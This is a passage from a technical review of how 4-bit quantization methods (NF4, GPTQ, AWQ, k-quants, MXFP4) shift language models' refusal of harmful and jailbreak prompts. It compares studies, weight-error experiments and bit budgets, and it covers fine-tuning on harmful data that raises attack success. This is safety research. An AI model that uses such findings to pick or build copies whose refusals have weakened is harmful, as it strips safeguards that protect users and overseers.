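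There is almost no direct evidence on whether NF4 preserves refusal better or worse than the other three methods on the same model and prompts. Abbas and colleagues tested NF4 but no other 4-bit method, and they caution that GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF copies may behave differently. Kadadekar, Kharinaev and colleagues, Agnihotri and colleagues, and Prasad and Pal did not test NF4. Results from QLoRA models can't isolate NF4's effect, because those models have also had further training.

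Two models appear in both Abbas and colleagues' study and Kadadekar's audit, so the methods can be compared indirectly. All the figures are percentage-point changes in the refusal rate, with refusals counted by keyword.

| Model | NF4 | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | −3.2 | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | −4.1 | −24.5 | −47.7 |

On these two models, NF4's refusal results look much more like the k-quant's than like AWQ's or GPTQ's. But the NF4 column comes from AdvBench alone, while more than half of Kadadekar's prompts were jailbreaks, which are harder to refuse. The keyword lists and the software also differed. One could test whether the gap is real, using little compute, by running Kadadekar's 220 prompts in Transformers on NF4 copies of the same two models and on their 16-bit originals.

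## The case that each build's own rounding error decides

Neither the method nor the model accounts for all of these results. For example, refusal fell in all five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds, but AWQ lowered it in at most two of Prasad and Pal's nine models. Kaya proposes another explanation. A 4-bit build is the original model plus one set of small errors in its weights, out of countless possible sets with the same overall size. If refusal depends on which weights went up and which went down, it can rise in one build and fall in another even when the two share a model, a bit width or a method.

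A competing explanation is that the direction of the change depends on the model, so any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding error would make one model refuse more and another refuse less. Audits would then disagree because they tested different models. To tell the two explanations apart, Kaya disturbed the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in patterns that no quantizer produces.

### Two settings and an 8-bit comparison

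Kaya tested three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for running language models on Apple computers, using its default of round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights. Each build received the same prompts as its 16-bit original. The models always generated the most likely next token, up to a limit of 128 tokens per reply. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, then classified each reply by whether it complied with the request.

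In the forced setting, the test used 562 harmful requests and set the first eight tokens of each reply to a compliant opening, which the model then continued. Refusal depends heavily on the opening words, so this setting should make any weakening easy to detect. In the free setting, the model received WildJailbreak prompts and opened its reply itself. Kaya explored this setting with 200 prompts and kept another 400 for the actual test.

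Individual answers flip easily, so an 8-bit build of each model served as the null, showing how much the results move when quantization does almost nothing. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two models that pick one option from a fixed list. With the weights unchanged, restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size altered up to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. A Q4_K_M build of the larger model made 436 of 31,275 decisions worse, yet its total score fell by only six. In the forced setting, Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the rate of harmful replies by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

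Kaya pre-registered the main tests, fixing the plan for each before the data existed. The plans are entries dated 10 to 14 November 2026 in a private code repository. Other researchers can request the repository, but readers have to take the dates partly on trust. Most of the tests of other quantizers came last and covered only the two models that had already shifted.

### Two shifts with opposite signs

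The table gives the percentage-point change, from the 16-bit original to the 4-bit build, in the share of replies the judge rated harmful or compliant.

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free opening | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced opening | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

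When the opening of the reply was forced, the original Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 18.0% of its replies, and the 4-bit build did so in 24.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 2.8 to 9.8 percentage points. Only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful on 68 prompts, and only the original's was harmful on 33.

Kaya also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Part of the gap comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself.

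The human estimate also depends on few labels. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's two verdicts differed, but only 50 of the other 461, and weighted those 50 to represent the rest. The 101 pairs contribute 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a handful of pairs, some of which stand for almost 16 prompts each. With a second judge model, Llama Guard 3, the rise was 11.0 points, so the rise itself is well supported but its size is uncertain.

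Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way in the free setting, complying with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a drop of 10.3 points with an interval from 6.2 to 14.0. Its 8-bit build dropped by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Kaya first saw a 14.5-point drop on the 200 exploratory prompts and predicted the direction before running the other 400. Qwen3-4B's results show why the second set was necessary, since its compliance rose by 10.0 points on the exploratory prompts but by only 3.8 on the other 400.

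The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in jailbreak style, so the drop doesn't mean it recognises harm better. Its refusal rate on XSTest's plain safe questions hardly changed.

General damage doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured how much less likely the original model's own harmless replies were under each 4-bit build. Llama's drop was the smallest of the three models, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-3B's, yet Llama had the largest shift in the free setting.

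### Errors of the same size in other patterns

For each weight matrix *W*, Kaya calculated the rounding error *E*. New 16-bit models then combined *W* with altered versions of *E*:

1. The mirror, *W* − *E*, moves every weight as far as rounding did, but in the opposite direction.
2. Three shuffled builds keep the same errors within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights at random.
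3. Three Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise from a normal distribution, scaled so that the total size in each row of the matrix stays the same.
4. Two scaled builds, *W* + *aE* with *a* = ½ and *a* = 2, keep the pattern but halve or double every error.

The group of four weights from the first rounding example shows what each step does. The shuffled and Gaussian rows are single illustrative draws.

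| Build | Weights | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original, *W* | 0.70, −0.33, 0.12, 0.04 | 0 |
| 4-bit, *W* + *E* | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.0029 |
| Mirror, *W* − *E* | 0.70, −0.36, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.0029 |
| Shuffled | 0.66, −0.33, 0.15, 0.02 | 0.0029 |
| Gaussian | 0.710, −0.380, 0.134, 0.030 | 0.0029 |
| Half, *W* + ½*E* | 0.70, −0.315, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| Double, *W* + 2*E* | 0.70, −0.27, 0.08, −0.04 | 0.0116 |

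To see why these builds separate the pattern of an error from its size, suppose that each weight has a small influence *g* on compliance, positive if raising the weight makes the model comply more. For small errors, the change in compliance is then roughly

shift ≈ Σ *gᵢEᵢ*

Reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of this sum, and doubling every error doubles it. Shuffling the errors assigns them to the wrong weights, so their effects tend to cancel. If any disturbance instead pushed the model in the same direction, the sign of the errors wouldn't matter, and the mirror, shuffled and Gaussian builds would all move in the same direction as the real one.

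The results are in percentage points. The second row is a check on the procedure, because a 16-bit model with the real error added should behave like the 4-bit build.

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, free opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
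| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The mirror moved both models in the opposite direction to the real error. Neither mirror result is quite significant alone, but in both models the mirror differs clearly from the real build. Half of that difference is the part of the shift that depends on the error's sign, which is +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama. The remaining +1.6 and −3.3 points don't depend on the sign, so up to a third of Llama's shift could come from a tendency of the model to move in that direction under either error.

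The scaled series is the most persuasive result. From the mirrored error through the half-size and real errors to the doubled one, compliance rose almost linearly in Qwen, by 4.6 points per unit of error, and fell almost linearly in Llama, by 7.2. The doubled errors damaged the models' general ability much more than the others did, but the trend is visible without them. The half-size error reduced Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points, yet it barely changed the probability Llama assigned to ordinary replies, so a perplexity test would probably have missed it.

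### What six random draws can show

The six random errors changed the refusal rate by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. This is Kaya's main evidence against a consistent shift in one direction, but the individual results varied widely. Three of Llama's six draws have intervals that exclude zero, two below and one above.

The real error moved Llama 9.1 points further than the average random one, with an interval from 5.9 to 12.3. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of the six random errors. Calculated roughly from the table, the random draws have a standard deviation of about 2 points for Qwen and 5 for Llama, which puts the real shifts about 2.8 and 1.8 standard deviations from the random averages. A random error could therefore occasionally produce a shift as large as the Llama build's.

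This makes it doubtful that rounding had any effect on Llama that random noise couldn't have. It is still consistent with the view that each build's own rounding error determines how often it refuses. If random errors of equal size can move compliance by 6 or 7 points either way, two builds can easily differ by luck.

Llama's shuffled and Gaussian draws also differ from each other. The shuffled ones average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and the Gaussian ones average +2.5. With three draws of each, the difference could be chance. It could also be real, because a shuffled build keeps the large errors in the same groups of weights, while Gaussian noise spreads them evenly along the row. In that case the location of the large errors would matter as well as their signs, and a quantization method can influence location.

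Masud and Shefa (2026) found a similar spread in a different behavior in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from another copy that had instructions to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained models still picked up the preference. Asked for their favorite animal, they gave "panda" a probability of 53–56%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. Masud and Shefa then quantized the panda-preferring models to 4 bits with NF4 and with HQQ, another method that needs no calibration data. HQQ raised the probability to 61–67% and NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, although the two methods' total errors differed in size by only about 4%.

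Across four random shuffles of HQQ's errors, the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. Masud and Shefa had trained two models separately, and both responded similarly to three of the four shuffles, so measurement noise is an unlikely cause of this variation. Reversing HQQ's errors only weakened the preference to 0.90 times its original strength, so the effect was less symmetric than in Kaya's study.

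A preference for pandas differs from refusal, and the comparison may exaggerate the risk. When Masud and Shefa trained models on text that stated the preference openly, the shuffled and reversed errors left it at 0.64 to 1.02 times its original strength, and NF4 and HQQ both left it nearly unchanged. Developers train refusal on explicit examples, so refusal may resemble the openly stated preference. But the openly trained models also had much shorter training, and the size of the weight changes could explain their stability.

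The one comparable reversal in refusal itself comes from Abbas and colleagues. They found that SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate on AdvBench was 10.2 points higher than the original model's in the 8-bit format of bitsandbytes, and 18.5 points lower in NF4. The 8-bit format also rounds the activations, so the two builds differ in more than their weight errors. The result also shows that an 8-bit build doesn't always behave like the original.

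### Three algorithms in one format

Artificial errors, such as mirrored or shuffled ones, can show that the pattern matters, but users don't choose between them. Kaya's cleanest test of a choice users do make compares round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ inside mlx-lm. All three write the same format (4-bit codes, groups of 64, 4.50 bits per weight), and the same software runs the builds. AWQ and GPTQ used 128 passages of 512 tokens from mlx-lm's default calibration text. Any difference between the builds must therefore come from how the algorithms choose the stored values, including their use of that text.

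| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, free opening |
|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | +6.2 (2.8 to 9.8) | −10.3 (−14.0 to −6.2) |
| AWQ | +4.8 (1.4 to 8.2) | +1.0 (−3.0 to 4.8) |
| GPTQ | no usable build | −5.2 (−9.2 to −1.2) |

On Llama, the choice of algorithm changed how often the model complied. The AWQ build behaved like the original, while the round-to-nearest build complied much less often, and the intervals for these two builds don't overlap. GPTQ fell between them. On Qwen, switching from round-to-nearest to AWQ made almost no difference. So the method can matter at a fixed number of bits, but a user couldn't have predicted its effect on one model from its effect on the other. Q4_K_M, which uses a different format and software, shifted neither model.

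Kaya also measured the similarity of the methods' errors by their cosine, which is 1 for errors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On Llama, the cosine with round-to-nearest's errors was 0.32 for GPTQ and 0.13 for AWQ, which fits the order of the shifts. On Qwen, it was only 0.04 for AWQ, yet the AWQ and round-to-nearest builds shifted by almost the same amount. AWQ rescales whole channels before rounding, so its weights aren't directly comparable with the originals, and the low cosines may understate the similarity. Alternatively, something common to both methods may push Qwen towards compliance, an effect that random errors would not reproduce.

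The size of the errors doesn't explain the order on Llama either. GPTQ's typical error there was 11.1% of the size of the weights, compared with 9.3% for round-to-nearest, but its shift was only half as large.

These results also differ from Kadadekar's for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Refusal fell by more than 20 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, while Kaya's AWQ build showed no clear change and Kaya's GPTQ build became less compliant. The two studies used different tools, group sizes, calibration text and prompts, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But it does show that knowing a build is a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B isn't enough to predict whether refusal will rise or fall.

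### Whether a method shapes its errors in a consistent way

A weak point in the view that each build's own rounding error decides how often it refuses is that real methods don't produce random errors. GPTQ arranges its errors to cancel on the calibration text, AWQ keeps them small where the inputs are large, and NF4 allows bigger errors on bigger weights. Every build made with a given method shares that method's pattern. If one of these patterns affected refusal, the method would shift the refusal rate in the same direction in most models, and six random draws on two models couldn't rule that out.

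Work on general ability suggests that such features can matter a great deal. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 8-bit rounding of weights and activations with artificial errors of equal size. Whether the artificial errors followed a normal distribution, a uniform one or a random choice between two fixed values made little difference. But errors that were largest on the large values did the least harm, while errors that were largest on the small values almost destroyed the models' performance. NF4's errors are bigger on bigger weights, so they should be relatively harmless. However, Gong and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the last word of a passage, not whether it refused.

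Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found another systematic effect. When they rounded activations to 4 bits, many small values became zero together. This damaged the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt far more than Gaussian noise of the same size did, or the same errors with random signs. The four methods compared here leave activations at higher precision, so the finding is only an analogy, but it shows that rounding can do consistent damage that a random control misses.

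Random noise sometimes predicts the effects of weight rounding well. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) uses random noise to estimate how often quantization changes the decisions of reward models, which score replies for use in training. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, the estimate was higher than the actual number of changes. But when Qwen2.5-3B acted as a judge under 4-bit round-to-nearest, 37.6% of its decisions changed, compared with the 23.6% that the noise model predicted. Qwen2.5-3B is also one of Kaya's two affected models.

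The original model matters too. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much quantization lowered the probability that models assigned to each of 10,000 web documents. They compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit builds across four models, mostly made with AWQ, GPTQ and NF4. Largely the same documents were affected most whatever the method, with an average correlation of 0.82. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole abilities. In four of five models, largely the same abilities failed first under 2-bit quantization as under most kinds of random damage, but the overlap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B.

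These findings conflict with Kaya's less than they seem to. Damage to a model almost always raises its loss on ordinary text, but it can move a borderline reply towards either refusal or compliance. The original model may determine which prompts are borderline, and the particular rounding error may determine whether the model refuses them. Nobody has tested this combination directly.

Chang and colleagues also provide weak evidence that the method itself has an effect. They varied GPTQ's damping and column order on a 3-bit Qwen2.5-7B, and the losses of the resulting builds correlated at 0.93. Builds of that model made with different methods correlated at 0.66 on average. The comparison is loose because the second figure includes 4-bit builds, but it suggests that two GPTQ builds resemble each other more than either resembles an AWQ build.

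Kadadekar's audit is the hardest result to reconcile with Kaya's view. If each build's error were equally likely to raise or lower refusal, the chance of all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds refusing less often would be about 1 in 2,000. Even if builds of the same model always shifted in the same direction, the chance of all six models refusing less often would be only 1 in 64. Something those builds had in common probably lowered refusal, whether the methods, the Wikipedia calibration text or the software that ran them.

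A researcher could separate the effect of the method from the rounding error of a single build by making perhaps ten AWQ and ten GPTQ copies of each of several models, varying only the sample of calibration text. If a model's AWQ copies differed from each other in how often they refused as much as they differed from its GPTQ copies, each build's rounding error would matter more than the method. None of the refusal studies compared here made more than one copy of a model with each method and group of settings.

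## Whether the formats really store the same number of bits

Q4_K_M may refuse more often than AWQ or GPTQ only because it uses 6-bit codes for some of its matrices, which keeps its weights closer to the originals. This would be a simpler explanation for the losses in Kadadekar's audit than either the method or the pattern of one build's rounding error. To test it, we need to know how many bits each format really stores, and where.

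### Counting the scales

The extra storage per weight is the number of bits used for the values a group of weights shares, divided by the number of weights in the group. A GPTQ or AWQ file usually stores a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset for every 128 weights, which adds 20/128, or about 0.16, bits per weight.

| Format | Bits in each code | Shared numbers, in bits per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
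| GPTQ or AWQ, groups of 128 | 4 | (16 + 4) / 128 = 0.16 | 4.16 |
| NF4 | 4 | 32 / 64 = 0.50 | 4.50 |
| NF4 with double quantization | 4 | 8 / 64 + 32 / (64 × 256) = 0.13 | 4.13 |
| Q4_K | 4 | 128 / 256 = 0.50 | 4.50 |
| Q6_K | 6 | (16 × 8 + 16) / 256 = 0.56 | 6.56 |

The k-quant totals agree with published figures. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* gives 4.5 bits per weight for Q4_K, and Hugging Face lists 6.5625 for Q6_K. Within a single matrix, Q4_K therefore takes the same space as NF4 without double quantization, and about 8% more than GPTQ or AWQ.

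In return, Q4_K's smaller groups allow a finer grid. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the lowest and highest weights are on average about 5.2 standard deviations apart in a group of 128 and about 4.1 in a group of 32. Dividing each range into 15 steps gives steps of 0.35 and 0.28 standard deviations, so the smaller groups reduce the typical rounding error by about 20%, while adding one bit to each code would halve it.

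### Why Q4_K_M has no single size

Q4_K_M mixes Q4_K and Q6_K, so its average depends on how much of the model gets the 6-bit type. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output layer and the selected value and down-projection matrices contain about 19% of the weights:

0.81 × 4.50 + 0.19 × 6.56 = 4.89 bits per weight

This matches the figure of 4.8944 in llama.cpp's documentation. An older version of the same page gives 4.84 for Llama-2-7B, which has a much smaller output layer because its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000.

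Kaya's Q4_K_M builds of two 3-billion-parameter models used an average of 5.00 bits per weight. Small models often use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output layer, and llama.cpp stores this shared matrix in 6-bit codes. In Llama-3.2-3B, it holds 12% of all the weights. The 6-bit codes in this matrix and in the value and down-projection matrices cover about a quarter of the model, which raises the average.

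Banterhearts lists Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits per weight and AWQ and GPTQ at about 4.0, a difference of about 0.85 bits. These are nominal values, the same for every model, and the actual values can differ. Banterhearts lists Q2_K at 2.5 bits, for example, but the measured value in llama.cpp for Llama-3.1-8B is 3.16.

### Counting the whole file

That advantage disappears in many complete files, because GPTQ and AWQ tools usually leave the embeddings and the output layer at 16 bits. In a small model with a large vocabulary, those parts take up much of the file. Llama-3.2-1B has 1,236 million weights, and 263 million of them are in the shared embedding matrix. With GPTQ or AWQ in groups of 128, the average is:

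(263 × 16 + 973 × 4.16) / 1,236 ≈ 6.7 bits per weight

A Q4_K_M file of the same model averages about 5.2 bits per weight. An NF4 copy, which also keeps the embeddings at 16 bits, averages 6.9, or 6.7 with double quantization.

The next table repeats the calculation for four models in Kadadekar's audit, using their published dimensions.

| Model | Share of weights in the embeddings and output layer | AWQ or GPTQ, whole file | Q4_K_M, whole file |
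|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Q4_K_M stores more bits than AWQ or GPTQ only on Mistral. On the other three models it stores fewer, yet it still kept more of the original model's refusals than they did. Llama-3.2-1B, whose AWQ and GPTQ files have the most bits per weight in the table, had the largest drop in refusals under both methods.

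If the tools left the embeddings at 16 bits, as they do by default, the calculation gives about 1.03 gigabytes each for the AWQ and GPTQ files of Llama-3.2-1B, and about 0.80 for the Q4_K_M file. That would also contradict one of Banterhearts' practical arguments, that AWQ and GPTQ save 0.1 to 0.2 gigabytes over Q4_K_M on small models.

### Counting only the layers

Bits could still explain the difference if the whole-file average is the wrong measure. Six-bit embeddings are already close to the originals, so storing them at 16 bits probably has little effect on refusal. The rounding that matters would then be in the attention and feed-forward layers, where Q4_K_M stores about 4.8 bits per weight in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 4.16 for AWQ and GPTQ.

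In this better version of the objection, where the bits are matters more than how many there are. A file can average many bits per weight because it stores some matrices with extra precision they hardly need, while the layers that produce a refusal get less.

The 3-bit k-quant, Q3_K_S, is a good test of whether extra bits explain the difference in refusals. In Llama-3.2-1B, it stores 3.44 bits per weight in the layers, compared with 4.16 for AWQ and GPTQ, and 6.56 in the embeddings, compared with 16. It therefore has fewer bits in every matrix, so it has no storage advantage regardless of which matrices matter most. Yet the Q3_K_S build refused far more of the harmful prompts than the AWQ and GPTQ builds.

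Group size doesn't support the objection either. Q3_K uses groups of 16 weights, but it has half as many levels as a 4-bit format. For normally distributed weights, its steps are about half a standard deviation wide, while those of a 4-bit format with groups of 128 are about a third of one. Plain rounding would therefore still do more damage at 3 bits.

The judge's refusal rates follow this pattern in all four small models:

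| Model | Q3_K_S | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.4% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.6% | 75.5% | 62.3% |
| phi-2 | 78.2% | no build | 41.9% |

The audit's differences in software and judges might explain part of the gap, but a shortage of bits can't.

The 3-bit comparison is more convincing than the Q2_K results because the keyword count and the judge's count agree on it. By the judge's count, Q2_K also refused more often than AWQ and GPTQ on all four models, but Banterhearts suspects that the judge counted some garbled Q2_K replies as refusals. The keyword count also gives a different order on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Q2_K refused 34.1% of the prompts and AWQ refused 59.5%.

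### Kaya's builds at different sizes

Kadadekar's audit changes the method, the bits and the software together. Kaya's study varies the storage more carefully. Besides the default build with groups of 64, it includes:

- a build with groups of 32, which raises the storage from 4.50 to 5.00 bits per weight
- a mixed build, with 4-bit codes in most matrices and 6-bit codes in some
- a build in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in which 32 weights share a scale that must be a power of two

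The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points. The likelihood loss measures how much less probable each build makes the original Qwen2.5-3B's harmless replies, in natural-log units per token. A dash means Kaya doesn't report a comparable figure.

| Build | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss, Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, forced opening | Llama-3.2-3B, free opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
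| Round-to-nearest, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 | – |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Mixed 4/6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 | – |
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The shifts don't follow the number of bits in either column. On Qwen, the four builds other than AWQ and Q4_K_M differ from one another by more than chance would explain (the probability of such differences by chance is about 1 in 20,000 after correction). But the largest shift is in the mixed build, which has more bits than the default, and MXFP4, which has the fewest, shows almost no shift. The likelihood loss doesn't predict the shifts either, since MXFP4 had the largest loss on ordinary replies.

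Halving the group size from 64 to 32 weights reduced Qwen's shift from 6.2 points to 4.1. A reduction is expected, but a 2-point difference is well within the noise for 562 prompts. The smaller groups should reduce the rounding error by about 12%, and if the shift fell in proportion, it would still be about 5.5 points. This comparison therefore can't confirm that smaller groups preserve refusal behavior, but it does show that groups of 32 didn't eliminate the shift on this model.

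In the mixed build, the 6-bit matrices are the value and down projections in the first and last eighth of the layers and in every third layer between them, the same placement llama.cpp uses for Q4_K_M. If extra precision in those places protected refusal under Q4_K_M, the mixed build should have benefited too, but it shifted by 8.0 points. It may have moved in the same direction as the default build because the two share most of their other matrices.

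Q4_K_M also gives 6-bit codes to the shared embedding matrix, which the mixed build does not, and those extra bits might help. The other remaining differences that might help are Q4_K's groups of 32 and its search for each scale and minimum.

The MXFP4 build's result on Qwen looks reassuring only with eight forced tokens. With two, the build complied 3.6 points more often than the original, although that increase isn't significant after correction. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the build also failed to stop and went on to invent the user's next message, a fault that compliance rates don't measure.

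On Llama, MXFP4 reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by 16.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the default build. On Kaya's 200 exploratory prompts, the default build had the larger drop, 14.5 points compared with 11.0, so MXFP4 may not really have the larger effect. Both builds still clearly complied less, and both refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Both are among the smaller builds, so fewer bits don't always mean less refusal.

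### Five bits per weight in two formats

Comparing Q4_K_M with round-to-nearest in groups of 32 tests the objection most directly, because both average 5.00 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-3B. Compliance rose by 4.1 points in the round-to-nearest build and fell by 1.2 points in the Q4_K_M build, each compared with a 16-bit original run in the same software. Kaya concludes that Q4_K_M's larger bit budget doesn't explain why it left Qwen's behaviour unchanged.

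The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. If the uncertainty around +4.1 is about the same as around the default build's +6.2, the 5.3-point gap is only a little more than two standard errors, and Kaya doesn't report a direct test of it. The comparison also covers only one model, with a forced opening.

Builds with the same average can also distribute their bits differently. The round-to-nearest build stores every matrix at 5.00 bits per weight, while Q4_K_M stores about three-quarters of the weights at 4.50 bits and the rest at 6.56. If Q4_K_M's better result comes from extra bits, it must come from the weights stored at 6.56. Results from the mixed build suggest that the value and down projections alone aren't responsible.

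Q4_K_M still changed Qwen's answers enough to alter the judge's label on 15.8% of prompts, close to the default build's 18.0%. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. On Llama it changed 11.5% of the labels, again without a clear net shift.

### How much of the difference bits could explain

In the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, Q4_K_M uses groups of 32 weights instead of 128, and 6-bit codes for about 15% of the weights. As a rough upper estimate for Kadadekar's results, these two advantages together make the typical error about a quarter smaller than with 4-bit codes in groups of 128, assuming normally distributed weights and plain rounding. The scale search would reduce the error somewhat further.

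In Kaya's scaled builds, the change in compliance grew roughly in proportion to the error. If the same were true here, making the error a quarter smaller would reduce AWQ's loss of 62 points to about 46, but the Q4_K_M build lost only 3. The estimate ignores AWQ's protection of important channels. Refusal could also fall sharply once the error passes some threshold, which would make a small difference in precision matter much more. But that threshold would have to lie between Q4_K_M and AWQ, and Q3_K_S, which has coarser steps than either, showed no such fall.

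Bits and group size can therefore explain some of the difference between formats, but probably not most of it. The effect of group size is less certain, because only Kaya's, among the refusal studies compared here, varies it alone, and only between 64 and 32. Nobody has measured refusal in AWQ or GPTQ builds that differ only in whether they use groups of 128, like the usual files, or 32, like Q4_K.

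Existing tools can match the formats' sizes more closely. GPTQ with groups of 32 takes about 4.63 bits per weight in the layers. llama.cpp's quantize tool can store all the layers in plain Q4_K, at 4.50 bits, and keep the embeddings at 16. Each build's refusal rate could then be compared with that of the 16-bit original run in the same software. If the GPTQ build's rate still fell far more than the k-quant's, neither group size nor extra bits in the k-quant could be the reason.

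## Calibration data and what the quantizer is told to preserve

If a shortage of bits doesn't explain most of the refusals lost in Kadadekar's audit, the cause could be the quantizer's calibration data or its objective. The objective is the error the quantizer is designed to minimize, and the data determines which inputs count towards that error. Kadadekar calibrated the AWQ and GPTQ builds on Wikipedia articles, while k-quants need no calibration data by default.

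### Text that measures and text that trains

Quantization tools use sample text in two ways, which affect refusal very differently. GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp's importance matrix only measure the inputs that reach each layer as the model processes the text. Other tools train the model on the text, which makes it more likely to generate similar text.

Training a model on a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them teaches it to comply. If the same example is in the calibration sample, GPTQ instead tries to keep each layer's outputs on it close to the original model's, including any signals that would lead the original to refuse. Harmful requests in calibration text might therefore help preserve refusal.

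In the earlier example with two weights, a small share of harmful requests in the calibration sample could change the stored weights. The two inputs had the same sign nine times in ten, so GPTQ stored the weights as 0 and 0.20, and the output error was 0.12 whenever the signs differed. If harmful requests make up 3% of the sample and always produce inputs with opposite signs, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.746, just below the 0.75 threshold where the second weight's stored value changes. GPTQ then stores 0 and 0.10, and the error on those requests drops to 0.02. A real layer has thousands of inputs, so this example shows only that the mechanism is possible.

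AWQ should be less sensitive than GPTQ to a change in calibration text, because the text affects only the average input sizes, one exponent per layer and the clipping ranges. The importance matrix used with GGUF k-quants also relies only on averages.

None of the refusal studies compared here varies only the calibration text of a GPTQ, AWQ or importance-matrix build. Their results do show that quantization can reduce refusal without calibration text, since NF4 uses none and SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate still fell 18.5 points. Using calibration text also doesn't always reduce refusal. AWQ needs it, yet compliance rose in at most two of Prasad and Pal's nine models.

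There is evidence that the calibration text affects a model's general ability at 4 bits. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough for calibrating an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B but reduced accuracy at 4 bits, so they switched to OpenPlatypus, a set of instructions with answers.

### Harmful data in four methods

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compared harmful and harmless data directly. (They are a different team from the one that linked GPTQ to Babai's method.) They quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods:

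- AWQ, without any training
- AQLM, followed by fine-tuning
- LLM-QAT, which retrains all the weights while simulating the rounding
- QLoRA, which trains adapters on top of a 4-bit model

The last three used one of three datasets. The benign one came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The harmful one paired ten AdvBench instructions with replies that carried them out. The indirectly harmful one had ten examples that contained no toxic content but trained the model to obey every instruction.

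The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench for 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The second row comes from a separate test in which Chen and colleagues trained the 16-bit model on the same harmful data.

| Version | Benign data | Indirectly harmful data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no training | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 16-bit, with training | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
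| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| AWQ | 42.4% | 42.4% | 42.4% |

AWQ has the same figure in every column because the study treated it as a method that needs no data. AWQ does use calibration text, but the study didn't vary it. It isn't safe to conclude from the benign-data column that AWQ is the worst method in the table, level with QLoRA, or that it raised compliance from 0.3% to 42.4%, though the figures appear to show both.

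### How sampling inflated the AWQ figure

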